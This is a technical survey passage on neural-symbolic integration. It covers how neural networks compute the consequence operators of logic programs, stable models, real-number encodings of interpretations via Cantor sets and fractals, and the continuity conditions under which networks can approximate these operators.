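Programs with the same operator are called subsumption equivalent, and the name fits definite programs without variables. Suppose that two such programs have the same operator and that one contains the rule A ← B ∧ C. Applied to {B, C}, the operator yields A, so the other program must have a rule for A whose body contains no atoms other than B and C. Every rule in either program therefore has a counterpart in the other with the same head and no extra conditions. This can fail with negation. The rules C ← A ∧ B and C ← A ∧ ¬B together have the same operator as C ← A, although each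 has a condition that C ← A lacks.

Ordinary logical equivalence, which requires only the same models, is a different relation:

| Programs | Same models | Same fixed points | Same operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ← A ∧ B, C ← A ∧ ¬B / C ← A | yes | yes | yes |
| p, q ← p / p, q | yes | yes | no |
| p ← ¬q / q ← ¬p | yes | no | no |
| p ← p / no rules | yes | no | no |
| p ← q, q ← p / p ← p ∧ q, q ← p ∧ q | no | yes | no |

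Programs with the same operator have the same models and fixed points, because T_P determines both. The programs in the second row differ only in timing, since one network needs two rounds to reach the fixed point from the empty set and the other needs one. In the third row, both rules mean "p or q" in classical logic, but the first program's only supported model is {p} and the second's is {q}.

### Fixed points that stable semantics rejects

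Because atoms can support themselves circularly, T_P and any network that computes it can have fixed points that many programmers do not want, such as {p} for the program p ← p. To test whether an interpretation I is stable, we delete every ground rule whose body negates an atom in I, then remove the negated atoms from the remaining rules. The result is a definite program, whose least model is written GL_P(I) after Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz. I is stable if GL_P(I) = I. The program p ← p has no negation, so GL_P(I) = ∅ for every I, and only ∅ is stable.

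A network that starts from the empty set can still end up in an unwanted fixed point. Consider the program

s.
p ← ¬s.
p ← p.

In the first round s is not yet true, so the network derives both s and p. From then on the rule p ← p keeps p true, and the network settles on {s, p}, although the program's only stable model is {s}.

Hitzler describes a transformation that removes such fixed points. It repeatedly replaces each plain atom in a rule body with the body of a rule for that atom, and keeps only the rules that end up with no plain atoms in their bodies. He credits Matthias Wendt with the theorem that the consequence operator of the resulting program, fix(P), is GL_P. A network for fix(P) therefore has the stable models of P as its fixed points. In the example, fix(P) consists of s and p ← ¬s, and the network goes from ∅ to {s, p} and then to {s}. The new program can be much larger, though.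 If a rule has n plain atoms in its body and each of those atoms has two rules with one negated atom each, the transformation turns the rule into 2ⁿ rules.

The transformation needs the program's text, because T_P does not determine the stable models. The programs

p ← q, p ← ¬q, q ← p

and

p, q ← p

have the same operator: it always derives p, and it derives q whenever p is true. Both have the single fixed point {p, q}. In the second program this is a stable model. In the first, testing {p, q} deletes p ← ¬q and leaves only p and q supporting each other, so the program has no stable model. Someone who sees only a network that computes this operator cannot tell which case applies.

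Antić nevertheless defines stable models, also called answer sets, for networks directly. His consequence operator T_N maps a set I of active units to the units whose weighted input from I reaches their threshold. A further operator works with a lower and an upper bound:

Φ_N(I, J) = { a : a ∈ T_N(K) for every K with I ⊆ K ⊆ J }.

Φ_N(I, J) contains the units that turn on for every set K of active units with I ⊆ K ⊆ J. A set J is an answer set of the network if repeatedly applying Φ_N(·, J), starting from the empty set, eventually settles on J. For a single unit p with threshold 1 and a self-connection of weight 1, the fixed points of T_N are ∅ and {p}, but {p} is not an answer set because p does not turn on when K is empty. For two units p and q that each have threshold 0 and inhibit each other with weight −1, the answer sets are {p} and {q}.

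Antić proves that every network has the same answer sets as the weighted program with one rule per unit. If someone built the network from an unweighted program, these answer sets need not be that program's stable models. Φ_N depends only on T_N, so a network for the shared operator above has the answer set {p, q}, whichever program it came from.

Antić also assumes that an active unit stays active, or that its activity is stored, so that the network can reach stable configurations. Running the network under this assumption does not necessarily produce an answer set. Starting from the empty set, the two inhibiting units both turn on and stay on, but {p, q} is not an answer set.

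### Can any network encode anything?

Semantic encoding leaves the choice of map open, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, set out the objection that this makes the notion empty. The argument has three premises:

1. A network encodes L if the interpretations that the map assigns to its limit states, taken together, are the models of L.
2. Any map is allowed, provided that it ignores the hidden units.
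3. The network has a stable state that every run reaches.

We can choose a map that sends the stable state to the set of all models of L, so the network encodes L. Since L could be any consistent knowledge base, the network encodes all of them. For example, the three-atom network encodes "not A" if its stable state is mapped to the set of all interpretations in which A is false, even though its unit A is always on. Premise 1 is the definition, and many networks satisfy premise 3, so the replies have to restrict premise 2.

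The same problem arises for the theory that the mind is a kind of computer. Hilary Putnam argued that any physical system implements any automaton under a suitable assignment of states, and John Searle argued that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. d'Avila Garcez and Odense review several replies. Oron Shagrir requires the physical states to carry information about the outside world. Marcin Miłkowski requires the system's parts to relate to one another as the parts of the computation do, and Nicholas Shea requires the computation to benefit the organism. By analogy with Shea's reply, d'Avila Garcez and Odense count an encoding as interesting if it bears on how well the network learns its dataset. They concede that nobody has yet produced general conditions for this. The criterion also helps little with a hand-built network, which may never be trained.

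A more direct restriction is to let each atom depend on a single visible unit and to use one rule for turning values into truth values. This is too strict for programs with infinitely many atoms, because a finite network would run out of units. It also allows too much if the reader may choose which unit stands for which atom and how to read the values. The visible part of the three-atom network's stable state is (1, 0, 1). Reading 1 as true and renaming the units gives any interpretation with two true atoms, and reading 0 as true gives any with one. Reading both values as true makes every atom true, and reading both as false makes every atom false. The network could therefore encode a program with any of the eight interpretations as its only supported model.

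Requiring the network and T_P to agree on single steps does not suffice either. If M is a supported model of P, let i(x) = M for every state x. Then i(N(x)) = M = T_P(M) = T_P(i(x)), whatever the network does. For an acyclic program without variables, even the theorem's other conditions hold for any network that always converges, because M is the only supported model and T_P always reaches it. The map i therefore has to cover all interpretations, not just the models. If it also pairs states and interpretations one to one, the network must have the same pattern of transitions as T_P, but the choice of which state stands for which interpretation remains free. For example, a unit that always turns on computes the operator of the program containing only the fact p if 1 means true, and the operator of the program without rules if 0 means true.

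Real-valued units leave much more freedom, as recent work on causal abstraction shows. Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm under interventions. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives the strict version, called constructive abstraction. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the values of certain units with their values on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Other versions first apply an alignment map to the activations. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), if this map is unrestricted, every network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions. Roughly, the network must solve the task and be large enough, and its layers must lose almost no information. The map therefore needs to be restricted even when the comparison uses interventions.

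*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tests three kinds of one-to-one alignment map: the identity, linear maps that rotate the activations, and non-linear maps computed by a reversible neural network. In its experiments, the more complex maps match algorithms even to networks that do not solve the task. A match under a flexible map may therefore reflect the map's computing power, so it is useful to check whether the same kind of map also succeeds on a network that cannot do the task.

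The triviality objection does not apply to Hölldobler and Kalinke's translation, because they fix the unit and the truth values for each atom before the network runs, so the weights determine whether the step equation holds. Training can still erase the encoded rules. When researchers read a program out of a trained network, they choose the map afterwards, and the strength of their evidence depends on how tightly they restrict that choice.

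## Writing an infinite set of facts as a real number

The exact translation needs one unit per ground atom, so it cannot handle the even/odd program, whose function symbol s produces infinitely many atoms. Sharing threshold units among the atoms does not help, because n threshold units have only 2ⁿ states and infinitely many atoms have infinitely many interpretations. Some units therefore have to hold real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits.

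In *Logic Programs, Iterated Function Systems, and Recurrent Radial Basis Function Networks*, Bader and Hitzler use an encoding they credit to Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr. It turns an interpretation into a single number with one digit per atom.

### One digit per atom

Choose an injective level mapping and a whole number b as the base. The embedding ι maps an interpretation I to

ι(I) = Σ b^(−|A|), summing over the atoms A in I.

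The k-th digit after the point is 1 if the atom of level k is true and 0 if it is false. The level mapping has to be injective, because if two atoms A and B had the same level, the sets {A} and {B} would have the same number. Such a mapping always exists, since ground atoms are finite strings of symbols and can be put in a single list, shortest first.

With the numbering e(0), o(0), e(1), o(1), …, the intended model of the even/odd program occupies levels 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on. In base 4 the block of digits 1001 is worth 65/256, so the model becomes

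0.10011001…₄ = 65/256 + 65/256² + … = 65/255 = 13/51 ≈ 0.2549.

The empty set becomes 0, and the set of all atoms becomes 0.1111…₄ = 1/3.

Base 2 fails because it can map different interpretations to the same number. It maps {e(0)} to 0.1000…₂ = 1/2, and it maps the set of all atoms except e(0) to 0.0111…₂ = 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2, even though these two interpretations disagree on every atom. Similarly, 0.999… and 1 are the same number in base 10.

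A base of 3 or more avoids this. Suppose that I and J first disagree at level n, and that I contains the atom on that level. Then I has a lead of b^(−n). The digits after place n are worth at most b^(−n)/(b − 1) in total, so they can shrink or enlarge the lead by no more than that:

(b − 2)/(b − 1) · b^(−n) ≤ |ι(I) − ι(J)| ≤ b/(b − 1) · b^(−n).

The lower bound is 0 for b = 2, half of b^(−n) for b = 3, and two thirds of b^(−n) for b = 4. When the bound is positive, different interpretations get different numbers, so ι has an inverse on the set of numbers it produces.

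### The Cantor set

In base 4, an interpretation gets a number of at most 0.0111…₄ = 1/12 if e(0) is false and at least 1/4 if e(0) is true. Every number therefore lies in one of two intervals, [0, 1/12] or [1/4, 1/3]. Each interval has a similar gap in the middle that separates the interpretations without o(0) from those with it, and so on for every level. After n levels, 2ⁿ intervals of length 4^(−n)/3 remain. Their total length shrinks to zero as n grows, but uncountably many points are never removed. If every positive whole number is the level of some atom, these points are exactly the numbers ι(I).

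The surviving set C is a Cantor set. The classical version keeps the left and right thirds of every interval, which corresponds to using only the digits 0 and 2 in base 3. The sequence of left and right choices leading to a point gives its interpretation, with left for false and right for true. The sequence for the intended model is right, left, left, right, and then repeats.

Most real numbers do not encode any interpretation. For example, 0.1 is 0.01212…₄, which falls into the first gap. A network can easily output such a number, so reading its output as an interpretation requires a rounding rule.

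### Which interpretations are close

A network with smooth units gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it matters which interpretations get similar numbers. The relevant notion of closeness is the atomic topology. A sequence of interpretations converges to I in this topology if, for every atom, there is a step after which the atom always has the truth value it has in I. There need not be a single step after which this holds for all atoms. *Topological Aspects of First-Order Neural-Symbolic Integration* (Hitzler, 2005) describes the basic neighbourhoods, each of which contains all interpretations that assign given truth values to finitely many chosen atoms.

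The level metric expresses the same idea as a distance:

d(I, J) = 2^(−n), where n is the lowest level on which I and J disagree, and d(I, I) = 0.

With an injective level mapping, the same sequences converge in the metric and the topology, because an interpretation within 2^(−n) of I has to match I on only finitely many atoms, and any finite set of atoms lies below some level. Bader and Hitzler note that having finitely many atoms at each level is enough. If all atoms shared level 1, any two different interpretations would be at distance 1/2, and a sequence could converge only if it were eventually constant.

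The double inequality now shows that ι is a homeomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions. Two interpretations are close in the level metric if their first disagreement n is high, and the inequality makes their numbers close in exactly the same case. For b = 4, since 4^(−n) is the square of 2^(−n), it reads

⅔ d(I, J)² ≤ |ι(I) − ι(J)| ≤ 4⁄3 d(I, J)².

Because the encoding is a homeomorphism, a sequence of interpretations converges atom by atom exactly when the corresponding real numbers converge. The space of interpretations is compact, meaning that every sequence in it has a convergent subsequence. One can construct such a subsequence by keeping infinitely many members that agree on the atom of level 1, then infinitely many of those that agree on the atom of level 2, and so on, and picking a later member at each stage. Homeomorphisms preserve compactness,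 so the set C is compact too. Hitzler and colleagues can therefore use Funahashi's 1989 theorem, which applies to continuous functions on compact sets, to show that approximating networks exist.

### The operator as a function on numbers

The consequence operator becomes a function on C:

f_P(x) = ι(T_P(ι⁻¹(x))).

The function f_P decodes a number, applies one step of inference and encodes the result. So f_P(ι(I)) = ι(T_P(I)), and the same holds for any number of steps. A number is a fixed point of f_P exactly when it encodes a supported model. These results require only that ι is one-to-one. Because ι is also a homeomorphism, f_P is continuous exactly when T_P is, and whether T_P is continuous depends on the program.

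For the even/odd program, f_P is easy to describe on digits. It moves every digit one place to the right, flips those that came from odd places (the e-atoms, which occur negated) and puts a 1 in front for the fact e(0). Starting from the empty set in base 4 gives these numbers:

| Step | Digits in base 4 | Value | Distance from 13/51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000000… | 0 | 0.254902 |
| 1 | 0.11010101… | 0.316667 | 0.061765 |
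| 2 | 0.10111111… | 0.270833 | 0.015931 |
| 3 | 0.10001010… | 0.251042 | 0.003860 |
| 4 | 0.10010000… | 0.253906 | 0.000996 |
| 5 | 0.10011101… | 0.255143 | 0.000241 |
| 6 | 0.10011011… | 0.254964 | 0.000062 |

After k steps, the first k digits are final and the next one is wrong. The numbers therefore converge to 13/51, and each step divides the distance by about four.

### Graphs made of smaller copies

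When Bader and Hitzler plotted f_P for several programs, every graph looked like a fractal, a figure made of smaller copies of itself. Their simplest example is the program n(0), n(s(X)) ← n(X), with |n(k)| = k + 1. Its operator moves the digits one place to the right and puts a 1 in front, so in base 4

f_P(x) = x/4 + 1/4.

The graph lies on a straight line but has all the gaps of the Cantor set. It consists of two quarter-size copies of itself, produced by the maps (x, y) → (x/4, y/4 + 3/16) and (x, y) → (x/4 + 1/4, y/4 + 1/4).

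An iterated function system is a finite collection of maps that each shrink distances by at least a fixed factor. Exactly one non-empty compact set, called the attractor of the system, equals the union of its images under the maps. If any non-empty compact set, such as a filled square, is repeatedly replaced by the union of its images, the resulting sets converge to the attractor. The Cantor set is the attractor of x → x/b and x → x/b + 1/b.

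The even/odd program needs four maps because the pattern of its rules repeats every two levels. In base 4 they are:

| e(0), o(0) | New x | New y |
|---|---|---|
| false, false | x/16 | y/16 + 19/64 |
| false, true | x/16 + 1/16 | y/16 + 5/16 |
| true, false | x/16 + 1/4 | y/16 + 15/64 |
| true, true | x/16 + 5/16 | y/16 + 1/4 |

Dividing x by 16 moves every atom up two levels, so e(n) becomes e(n+1) and o(n) becomes o(n+1). The rules apply to n + 1 just as they do to n, so the output moves up two levels as well. The only exception is at the start of the number line, where the operator always derives e(0). The shifted output therefore always contains e(1), which should be there only if o(0) was true. The constants in the last column correct this and fill in the two new digits.

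Bader and Hitzler show that a system's attractor is the graph of f_P exactly when the attractor lies over all of C and each map sends points of the graph to points of the graph. They use this criterion to verify systems for the program above and for a variant of the even/odd program with the rule e(s(X)) ← ¬e(X).

They also prove that a suitable system exists whenever f_P is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that |f_P(x) − f_P(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for some constant L. The proof splits C into 2^P small pieces and defines a map for each one. Each map shrinks the x-coordinate into its piece and uses f_P of the result as the new y-coordinate. For large enough P, these maps shrink all distances.

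This theorem explains less than it seems to, because its argument works equally well for x², or any other Lipschitz function on C, whether or not the graph contains scaled copies of itself. The maps ignore the old y-coordinate and already contain f_P, so applying them all once to any set lying over C produces the complete graph. Bader and Hitzler acknowledge that the theorem offers no convenient way to construct a system. They also point out that their plots came from finite, though large, parts of the ground programs, and for a finite ground program f_P is always Lipschitz continuous. The plots are therefore little evidence about infinite programs in general.

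In terms of levels, f_P is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed number c such that the truth values up to level n after one step depend only on atoms up to level n + c. Programs that are acyclic with an injective level mapping satisfy this, with L = 1/(b − 2). Howard Blair supplied a program that does not:

p(X) ← p(g(X,X)).

The operator is continuous because each atom depends on only one other atom, but no injective level mapping makes it Lipschitz continuous. If one did, there would be a constant c such that p(g(t,t)) is at most c levels above p(t) for every term t. The chain p(t), p(g(t,t)), p(g(g(t,t),g(t,t))) and so on would then have an atom in every block of c consecutive levels above its start. There are infinitely many separate chains, since a term such as g(a,g(a,a)) begins a new one. Above the starts of any c + 1 chains, each block of c levels would have to hold at least c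 + 1 atoms, but an injective mapping allows only one atom per level.

For other programs, exact copies may not exist but approximate ones do. The interpolation method of Bader and Hitzler uses maps of the same simple form as in the table,

(x, y) → (x/b^P + d, y/b^P + f_P(d) − f_P(0)/b^P),

with one map for each of the 2^P numbers d whose digits after place P are all 0. The attractor is the graph of a function that agrees with f_P at these points. One of their examples is the program p(0), p(s(X)) ← p(X), p(X) ← ¬p(X). With |p(n)| = n + 1, every output digit after the first is 1 unless the input has a 0 followed by a 1 at that place. The maps miss such a pair if it straddles two blocks of P digits. For b = 4, the largest error is 1/15 for P = 1, 1/60 for P = 2 and 1/252 for P = 3.

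### A recurrent network that zooms in

Bader and Hitzler turn such a system into a recurrent network of radial basis units, which respond only to inputs near their own centre. The network's state consists of three numbers: a scale s, a position x and a running total y. It starts with s = 1, x = ι(I) and y = 0. The hidden layer has one unit per map, and only the unit whose piece of C contains x becomes active. If that unit belongs to the offset d and the constant h (the number added to y/b^P in the map), a round changes the state as follows:

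y → y + s·h, x → (x − d)·b^P, s → s/b^P.

The network thus reads off the first P digits of x, adds their contribution to the output and zooms in on the remaining digits. For the even/odd program and its intended model, x = 13/51, the rounds are:

| Round | Digits read | s before the round | h | y after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 15/64 | 0.234375 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 0.253906 |
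| 3 | 1, 0 | 1/256 | 15/64 | 0.254822 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 1/4096 | 5/16 | 0.254898 |

The total approaches 13/51 ≈ 0.254902, as expected for a fixed point. All these rounds together compute one application of T_P. To apply the operator again, the network has to restart with y as the new x.

The published unit widths make neighbouring intervals touch, so x = 1/16, the code of {o(0)}, activates two units at once. Reducing the interval width from 1/16 to 1/48 corrects this, because the narrower intervals do not touch and still cover all of C.

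If f_P is Lipschitz continuous, the function that the network approaches differs from f_P by at most (4 + L)/((b − 1)²·b^P). In base 4, doubling the number of hidden units cuts this bound to a quarter. Choosing P for a desired accuracy requires knowing L, and Bader and Hitzler know of no general method for finding it.

### What the digits keep and what they lose

If I ⊆ J, then ι(I) ≤ ι(J), because ι(J) has a digit 1 wherever ι(I) does. The converse fails. In base 4, {o(0)} gets 1/16 and the set of all atoms above level 2 gets 1/48, although neither set contains the other. As a result, a monotone operator can produce a function that decreases. For example, the program with clauses A ← B and B ← A has a monotone operator, but with A on level 1 and B on level 2, f_P maps 1/16 to 1/4 and 1/4 to 1/16.

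The encoding preserves distances only roughly, so an operator that shrinks distances between interpretations may not shrink the distances between their codes. The program p(s(X)) ← p(0), again with |p(n)| = n + 1, is an example. Its operator at least halves every distance in the level metric. But in base 3, {p(0)} and the set of all other atoms have the codes 1/3 and 1/6. f_P maps these codes to 1/6 and 0, which are just as far apart. In base 4 the distance halves, from 1/6 to 1/12.

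The distances also depend on the numbering. In base 4, getting e(0) wrong changes the code of the intended model by 1/4, while getting e(10) wrong changes it by about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Bader and colleagues treat this as a way to choose which atoms matter most, but nothing in the program makes e(0) more important than e(10). Continuity does not depend on the numbering, because every injective numbering gives the same atomic topology, but Lipschitz continuity does. For example, if the atoms n(0), n(2), n(4), … of the program n(0), n(s(X)) ← n(X) are given levels 1, 2, 4, 8, … and the odd-numbered atoms fill the remaining levels in order, then n(21), on level 15, depends on n(20), on level 1,024. This difference in levels keeps growing, so the function that was a straight line is still continuous but no longer Lipschitz continuous.

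The digits also don't show how atoms are built. The atoms e(0) and e(1) share a predicate, but the code represents them only as places 1 and 3. The single rule e(s(X)) ← o(X) becomes infinitely many separate dependencies between places. A regular numbering gives the graph a repeating pattern that reflects the variable X, but an irregular numbering can remove that pattern.

Splitting the code over several numbers restores part of this structure. Bader and colleagues and Witzel (2006), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration*, do so mainly because a computer stores only a limited number of digits. Each atom gets a level and a coordinate, and ι remains a homeomorphism. If the e-atoms go into one coordinate and the o-atoms into the other, the intended model becomes the point (0.1010…₄, 0.0101…₄) = (4/15, 1/15). The coordinate now identifies the predicate, but the term inside the atom is still represented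 only by its position in a list. Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler, in *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, call the representation of terms in networks the main question to answer. Earlier systems stored terms directly as fixed-length vectors, but in tests they could not reliably recall terms nested more than five deep.

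## When a consequence operator is continuous

The function f_P carries out one step of inference on the numbers in the Cantor set C. Because it has infinitely many inputs, a finite network can usually only approximate it. Whether a network can approximate f_P as closely as desired on all inputs at once depends on whether T_P is continuous in the atomic topology.

### Funahashi's theorem

Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, proved the result this approach relies on. Let φ be a nonconstant, bounded, increasing, continuous function, such as the sigmoid σ, and let f be a continuous real-valued function on a compact subset K of n-dimensional space. Then for every ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer of φ-units and a linear output unit computes a function that differs from f by less than ε at every point of K.

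The proof first extends f to the whole space and smooths it slightly. A formula by Irie and Miyake then expresses the smoothed function as an integral of bump-shaped functions over all weights and thresholds. Funahashi makes each bump from the difference of two shifted copies of φ, cuts the integral off at a finite range and replaces it with a finite sum. Each term of the sum needs two hidden units. The theorem gives no estimate of how many hidden units are needed for a given accuracy.

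The theorem implies that if f_P is continuous, then for every n some network gets the first n atoms of T_P(I) right for every interpretation I, including the infinite ones. In base 4, two interpretations that first disagree on level n have codes at least ⅔ · 4^(−n) apart. So if the network's output is always less than ⅓ · 4^(−n) from f_P(x), where x is the code of I, rounding it to the nearest code gives an interpretation that agrees with T_P(I) on the first n atoms.

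Continuity is also necessary, provided that the units themselves are continuous. Suppose that for every ε some continuous network g stays within ε of f_P on all of C. If y is close enough to x, then g(y) is within ε of g(x), so

|f_P(x) − f_P(y)| ≤ |f_P(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(y)| + |g(y) − f_P(y)| < 3ε,

which makes f_P continuous at x.

Even for very simple programs, we can expect a network of sigmoid units only to approximate f_P. Funahashi remarks that such a network computes an analytic function, one that a power series describes near every point, and that most continuous functions are not analytic. The program n(0), n(s(X)) ← n(X) does have an analytic f_P, x/4 + 1/4, but no such network matches it on C. If one did, the two functions would agree on the whole line, because both are analytic and C has accumulation points. But the network's output is bounded and x/4 + 1/4 is not.

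### Two meanings of "continuous"

Logic programmers often call T_P continuous in a different sense. They mean that it is order-continuous, which requires that T_P is monotone and that, whenever I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ I₂ ⊆ …, the union of the T_P(Iₙ) equals T_P of the union of the Iₙ. *Mathematical Aspects of Logic Programming Semantics* proves this for every definite program. It holds because every clause body is finite, which is also the reason behind the least-model theorem.

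Order continuity is also continuity in a topology, the Scott topology. There a sequence of interpretations converges to I if each atom of I is true from some point on. Atoms outside I are unconstrained, so every sequence converges to the empty set, and a sequence usually has many limits. The atomic topology also requires each atom outside I to be false from some point on. A network needs the atomic topology because the code of an interpretation has a digit for every atom, and the 0s for false atoms matter as much as the 1s for true ones.

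Neither kind of continuity implies the other:

| Program | Order-continuous | Continuous in the atomic topology |
|---|---|---|
| p(0), p(s(X)) ← p(X) | yes | yes |
| p(0), p(s(X)) ← ¬p(X) | no | yes |
| p ← q(X) | yes | no |
| p ← ¬q(X) | no | no |

The rule p ← q(X) derives p if q is true of at least one term. The interpretations {q(0)}, {q(s(0))}, {q(s(s(0)))}, … converge to the empty set in the atomic topology, since each q-atom is true in only one of them. T_P maps each of these interpretations to {p} but maps the empty set to itself, so it is not continuous in this topology. In the Scott topology, the images do converge to the image of the limit, because the constant sequence {p}, {p}, … also converges to the empty set.

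In base 4, with p on level 1 and q(sⁿ(0)) on level n + 2, the interpretations {q(sⁿ(0))} have codes 1/16, 1/64, 1/256, …, which converge to 0. The function f_P equals 1/4 at each of these codes and 0 at their limit. A continuous network cannot reproduce this jump, so its worst error is at least 1/8. A network that outputs 1/8 for every input has a worst error of exactly 1/8.

A steep sigmoid illustrates the failure. On interpretations without p, the network ½σ(βx) − ¼ is exactly right at 0 and approaches the right value, 1/4, as βx grows. With β = 1,000,000, it correctly outputs 0.25 for {q(s⁵(0))} but outputs about 0.0005 for {q(s¹²(0))}. A larger β only moves the error to larger numbers. The problem is logical. In the empty set, p is false because infinitely many atoms are false, and no finite number of them is enough to establish that p is false.

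Threshold units, which are not continuous, escape the argument. Writing [ ] for 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if not, we have

f_P(x) = ¼ (2 − [x ≤ 0] − [x ≥ ¼] − [x ≤ ¼])

for every x in C, so three threshold units and one unit that is always on compute f_P exactly. They do it by telling 0 apart from every 4^(−n), which requires unlimited precision. The trick also depends on f_P having only two jumps, at the codes of ∅ and {p}. For p ← ¬q(X), in a language with two further predicates, *Mathematical Aspects of Logic Programming Semantics* finds uncountably many points of discontinuity. A network with one input and N threshold units jumps at no more than N points. At any other discontinuity it is constant nearby, while f_P takes two values that differ by the digit for p, so its error reaches at least half that digit.

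### Finite dependence

Seda (1995) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for T_P to be continuous, and Hitzler and colleagues later derived them from a more general theorem. For a ground atom A, let B_A be the set of atoms that occur in the bodies of ground rules with head A. They call an operator T local if the truth value of A in T(I) depends only on the truth values that I gives to the atoms in B_A. T_P is local by definition. T is locally finite if, for every A and every I, there is a finite subset S of B_A such that T gives A the same value for every interpretation that agrees with I on S. By their theorem, a local operator is continuous in the atomic topology exactly when it is locally finite.

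Local finiteness implies continuity. Suppose T is locally finite and the sequence Iₙ converges to I. For each atom A, there is a finite set S of atoms whose truth values in I determine the truth value of A in T(I). From some n on, Iₙ agrees with I on S, so T(Iₙ) agrees with T(I) on A. Since this holds for every A, T(Iₙ) converges to T(I).

For the converse, suppose local finiteness fails for some A and I. Then for every n there is an interpretation Jₙ that agrees with I on the first n atoms of B_A, but T(Jₙ) and T(I) differ on A. Because T is local, we can change Jₙ outside B_A to match I there without affecting the value of T(Jₙ) on A. The Jₙ then converge to I, but T(Jₙ) still differs from T(I) on A, so T is not continuous.

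The finite set S may depend on I, but for a continuous operator a single finite set per atom is enough. Otherwise, for some atom A, there would be pairs Jₙ, Kₙ that agree on the first n atoms while T_P(Jₙ) and T_P(Kₙ) differ on A. Since the space is compact, some subsequence of the Jₙ converges to an interpretation I, and the matching Kₙ also converge to I. By continuity, T_P(Jₙ) and T_P(Kₙ) eventually agree with T_P(I) on A along this subsequence, which contradicts their differing on A. T_P is therefore continuous exactly when the truth value of each atom in T_P(I) is a Boolean function of a fixed finite set of atoms of I. Equivalently, some ground program, possibly infinite, has the same operator and only finitely many rules for each atom.

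Seda's criterion states the condition in terms of rules. If T_P derives A from I, some body for A is true in I, and the finitely many atoms in it serve as S. Only atoms that T_P does not derive can cause trouble. For those, a finite part of I has to refute all the rules at once:

*T_P is continuous if and only if, for every I and every A outside T_P(I) that heads some rule, there are finitely many atoms A₁, …, A_k true in I and B₁, …, B_m false in I such that every ground rule for A has some ¬Aᵢ or some Bⱼ in its body.*

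The "only if" half of the criterion fails for some programs that contain rules with contradictory bodies. For example, the operator of p ← q(X) ∧ ¬q(X) never derives anything, so it is constant and continuous, but refuting the rule's infinitely many bodies literal by literal takes infinitely many atoms. The criterion is correct once we delete such rules, which never apply.

In practice, a condition on the program text is easier to check. A program is covered if every variable in a rule's body also occurs in its head. Choosing a ground atom A as the head then fixes every variable, so each rule has at most one ground instance with head A. B_A is therefore finite for every A, and T_P is continuous. The even/odd program is covered, and so is Blair's program p(X) ← p(g(X,X)). For Blair's program, f_P is not Lipschitz continuous under any injective numbering, so Funahashi's theorem applies to some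 programs that the theorems about iterated function systems do not.

Many useful rules are not covered. In path(X,Z) ← edge(X,Y) ∧ path(Y,Z), the variable Y, which stands for an intermediate point, does not occur in the head. In a Datalog program T_P is still continuous, because there are only finitely many ground atoms. With function symbols, path(a,c) depends on infinitely many possible intermediate points, so T_P is discontinuous.

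*A Note on the Relationships between Logic Programs and Neural Networks* (Hitzler and Seda, 2000) also counts acyclic programs among those with continuous operators. This is true only if some suitable level mapping puts finitely many atoms on each level. The program p ← q(X) is acyclic, with every q-atom on level 1 and p on level 2. Its operator is discontinuous, even though two steps take every interpretation to the program's only fixed point, the empty set. Howard Blair suggested a sufficient condition for continuity to Hitzler and colleagues, which requires the level mapping to be injective and, for each A, the levels of the atoms in B_A to stay below some bound. B_A is then finite.

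A programmer can sometimes remove the offending variable by spreading the search over many steps. Compare the program q(X) ← q(X), p ← q(X), in which the q-atoms persist, with this covered one:

q(X) ← q(X).
find(X) ← q(X).
find(X) ← find(s(X)).
p ← find(0).

If only q(sⁿ(0)) is true at the start, the new program derives find(sⁿ(0)), then find for each smaller number, and reaches p after n + 2 steps. Every step is continuous. However, the new program has an additional supported model, in which no q-atom is true but p and every find-atom are. Each find-atom is supported by the next one, in an infinite chain. The original program has no such chain.

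### Discontinuous operators and approximation almost everywhere

Hitzler and Seda prove that T_P is measurable for every program, even when it is not continuous. A function is measurable if the inputs it sends into any given Borel set themselves form a Borel set. The Borel sets are those we get from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. T_P derives A from the interpretations that make at least one body for A true. Each body fixes finitely many truth values, so the interpretations that make it true form an open set. The union of these open sets is open, so both it and its complement are Borel sets.

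This argument shows more than measurability, because the union is open. If T_P derives A from I, it also derives A from every interpretation close enough to I. An atom derived from the limit of a sequence is therefore also derived from every term far enough along the sequence. However, an atom can be derived from every term but not from the limit, as happens with p when the limit is the empty set.

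Hitzler and colleagues later state the measurability result for all local operators, but it does not hold for all of them. The body of p ← q(X) ∧ ¬q(X) is never true, so a local operator in their sense may make p true on any set of interpretations of the q-atoms, including sets that are not Borel. Their proof treats the set of functions from an infinite B_A to the truth values as countable, but it is uncountable.

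Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, supply the matching theorem about networks. Let g be a measurable real function, μ a probability measure on the inputs, ε > 0, and φ any non-decreasing function that rises from 0 to 1, with or without jumps. Then a network with one hidden layer of φ-units computes a function f such that

μ{x : |f(x) − g(x)| > ε} < ε.

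The network may thus be badly wrong, but only on a set of inputs with probability below ε. Hitzler and Seda combine the two results to conclude that networks can approximate T_P in this sense for every normal program.

How useful this result is depends on μ. If μ is ordinary length on the interval from 0 to 1, the Cantor set has length zero, so the theorem does not constrain the network's output on the inputs that encode interpretations. If we set f_P to 0 outside the Cantor set, a network that always outputs 0 matches f_P exactly almost everywhere, for every program. Hitzler and colleagues acknowledge that the result is unsatisfactory because the Cantor set has length zero.

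The measure therefore has to be defined on C itself. A natural candidate is the coin-flip measure, which makes each atom true with probability ½, independently of the others. For p ← q(X), the probability that the first k q-atoms are all false is 2^(−k), so with probability 1 some q-atom is true. A network that always outputs p is then correct almost everywhere. It is wrong only at the empty set and {p}, where no q-atom is true and the rule does not derive p.

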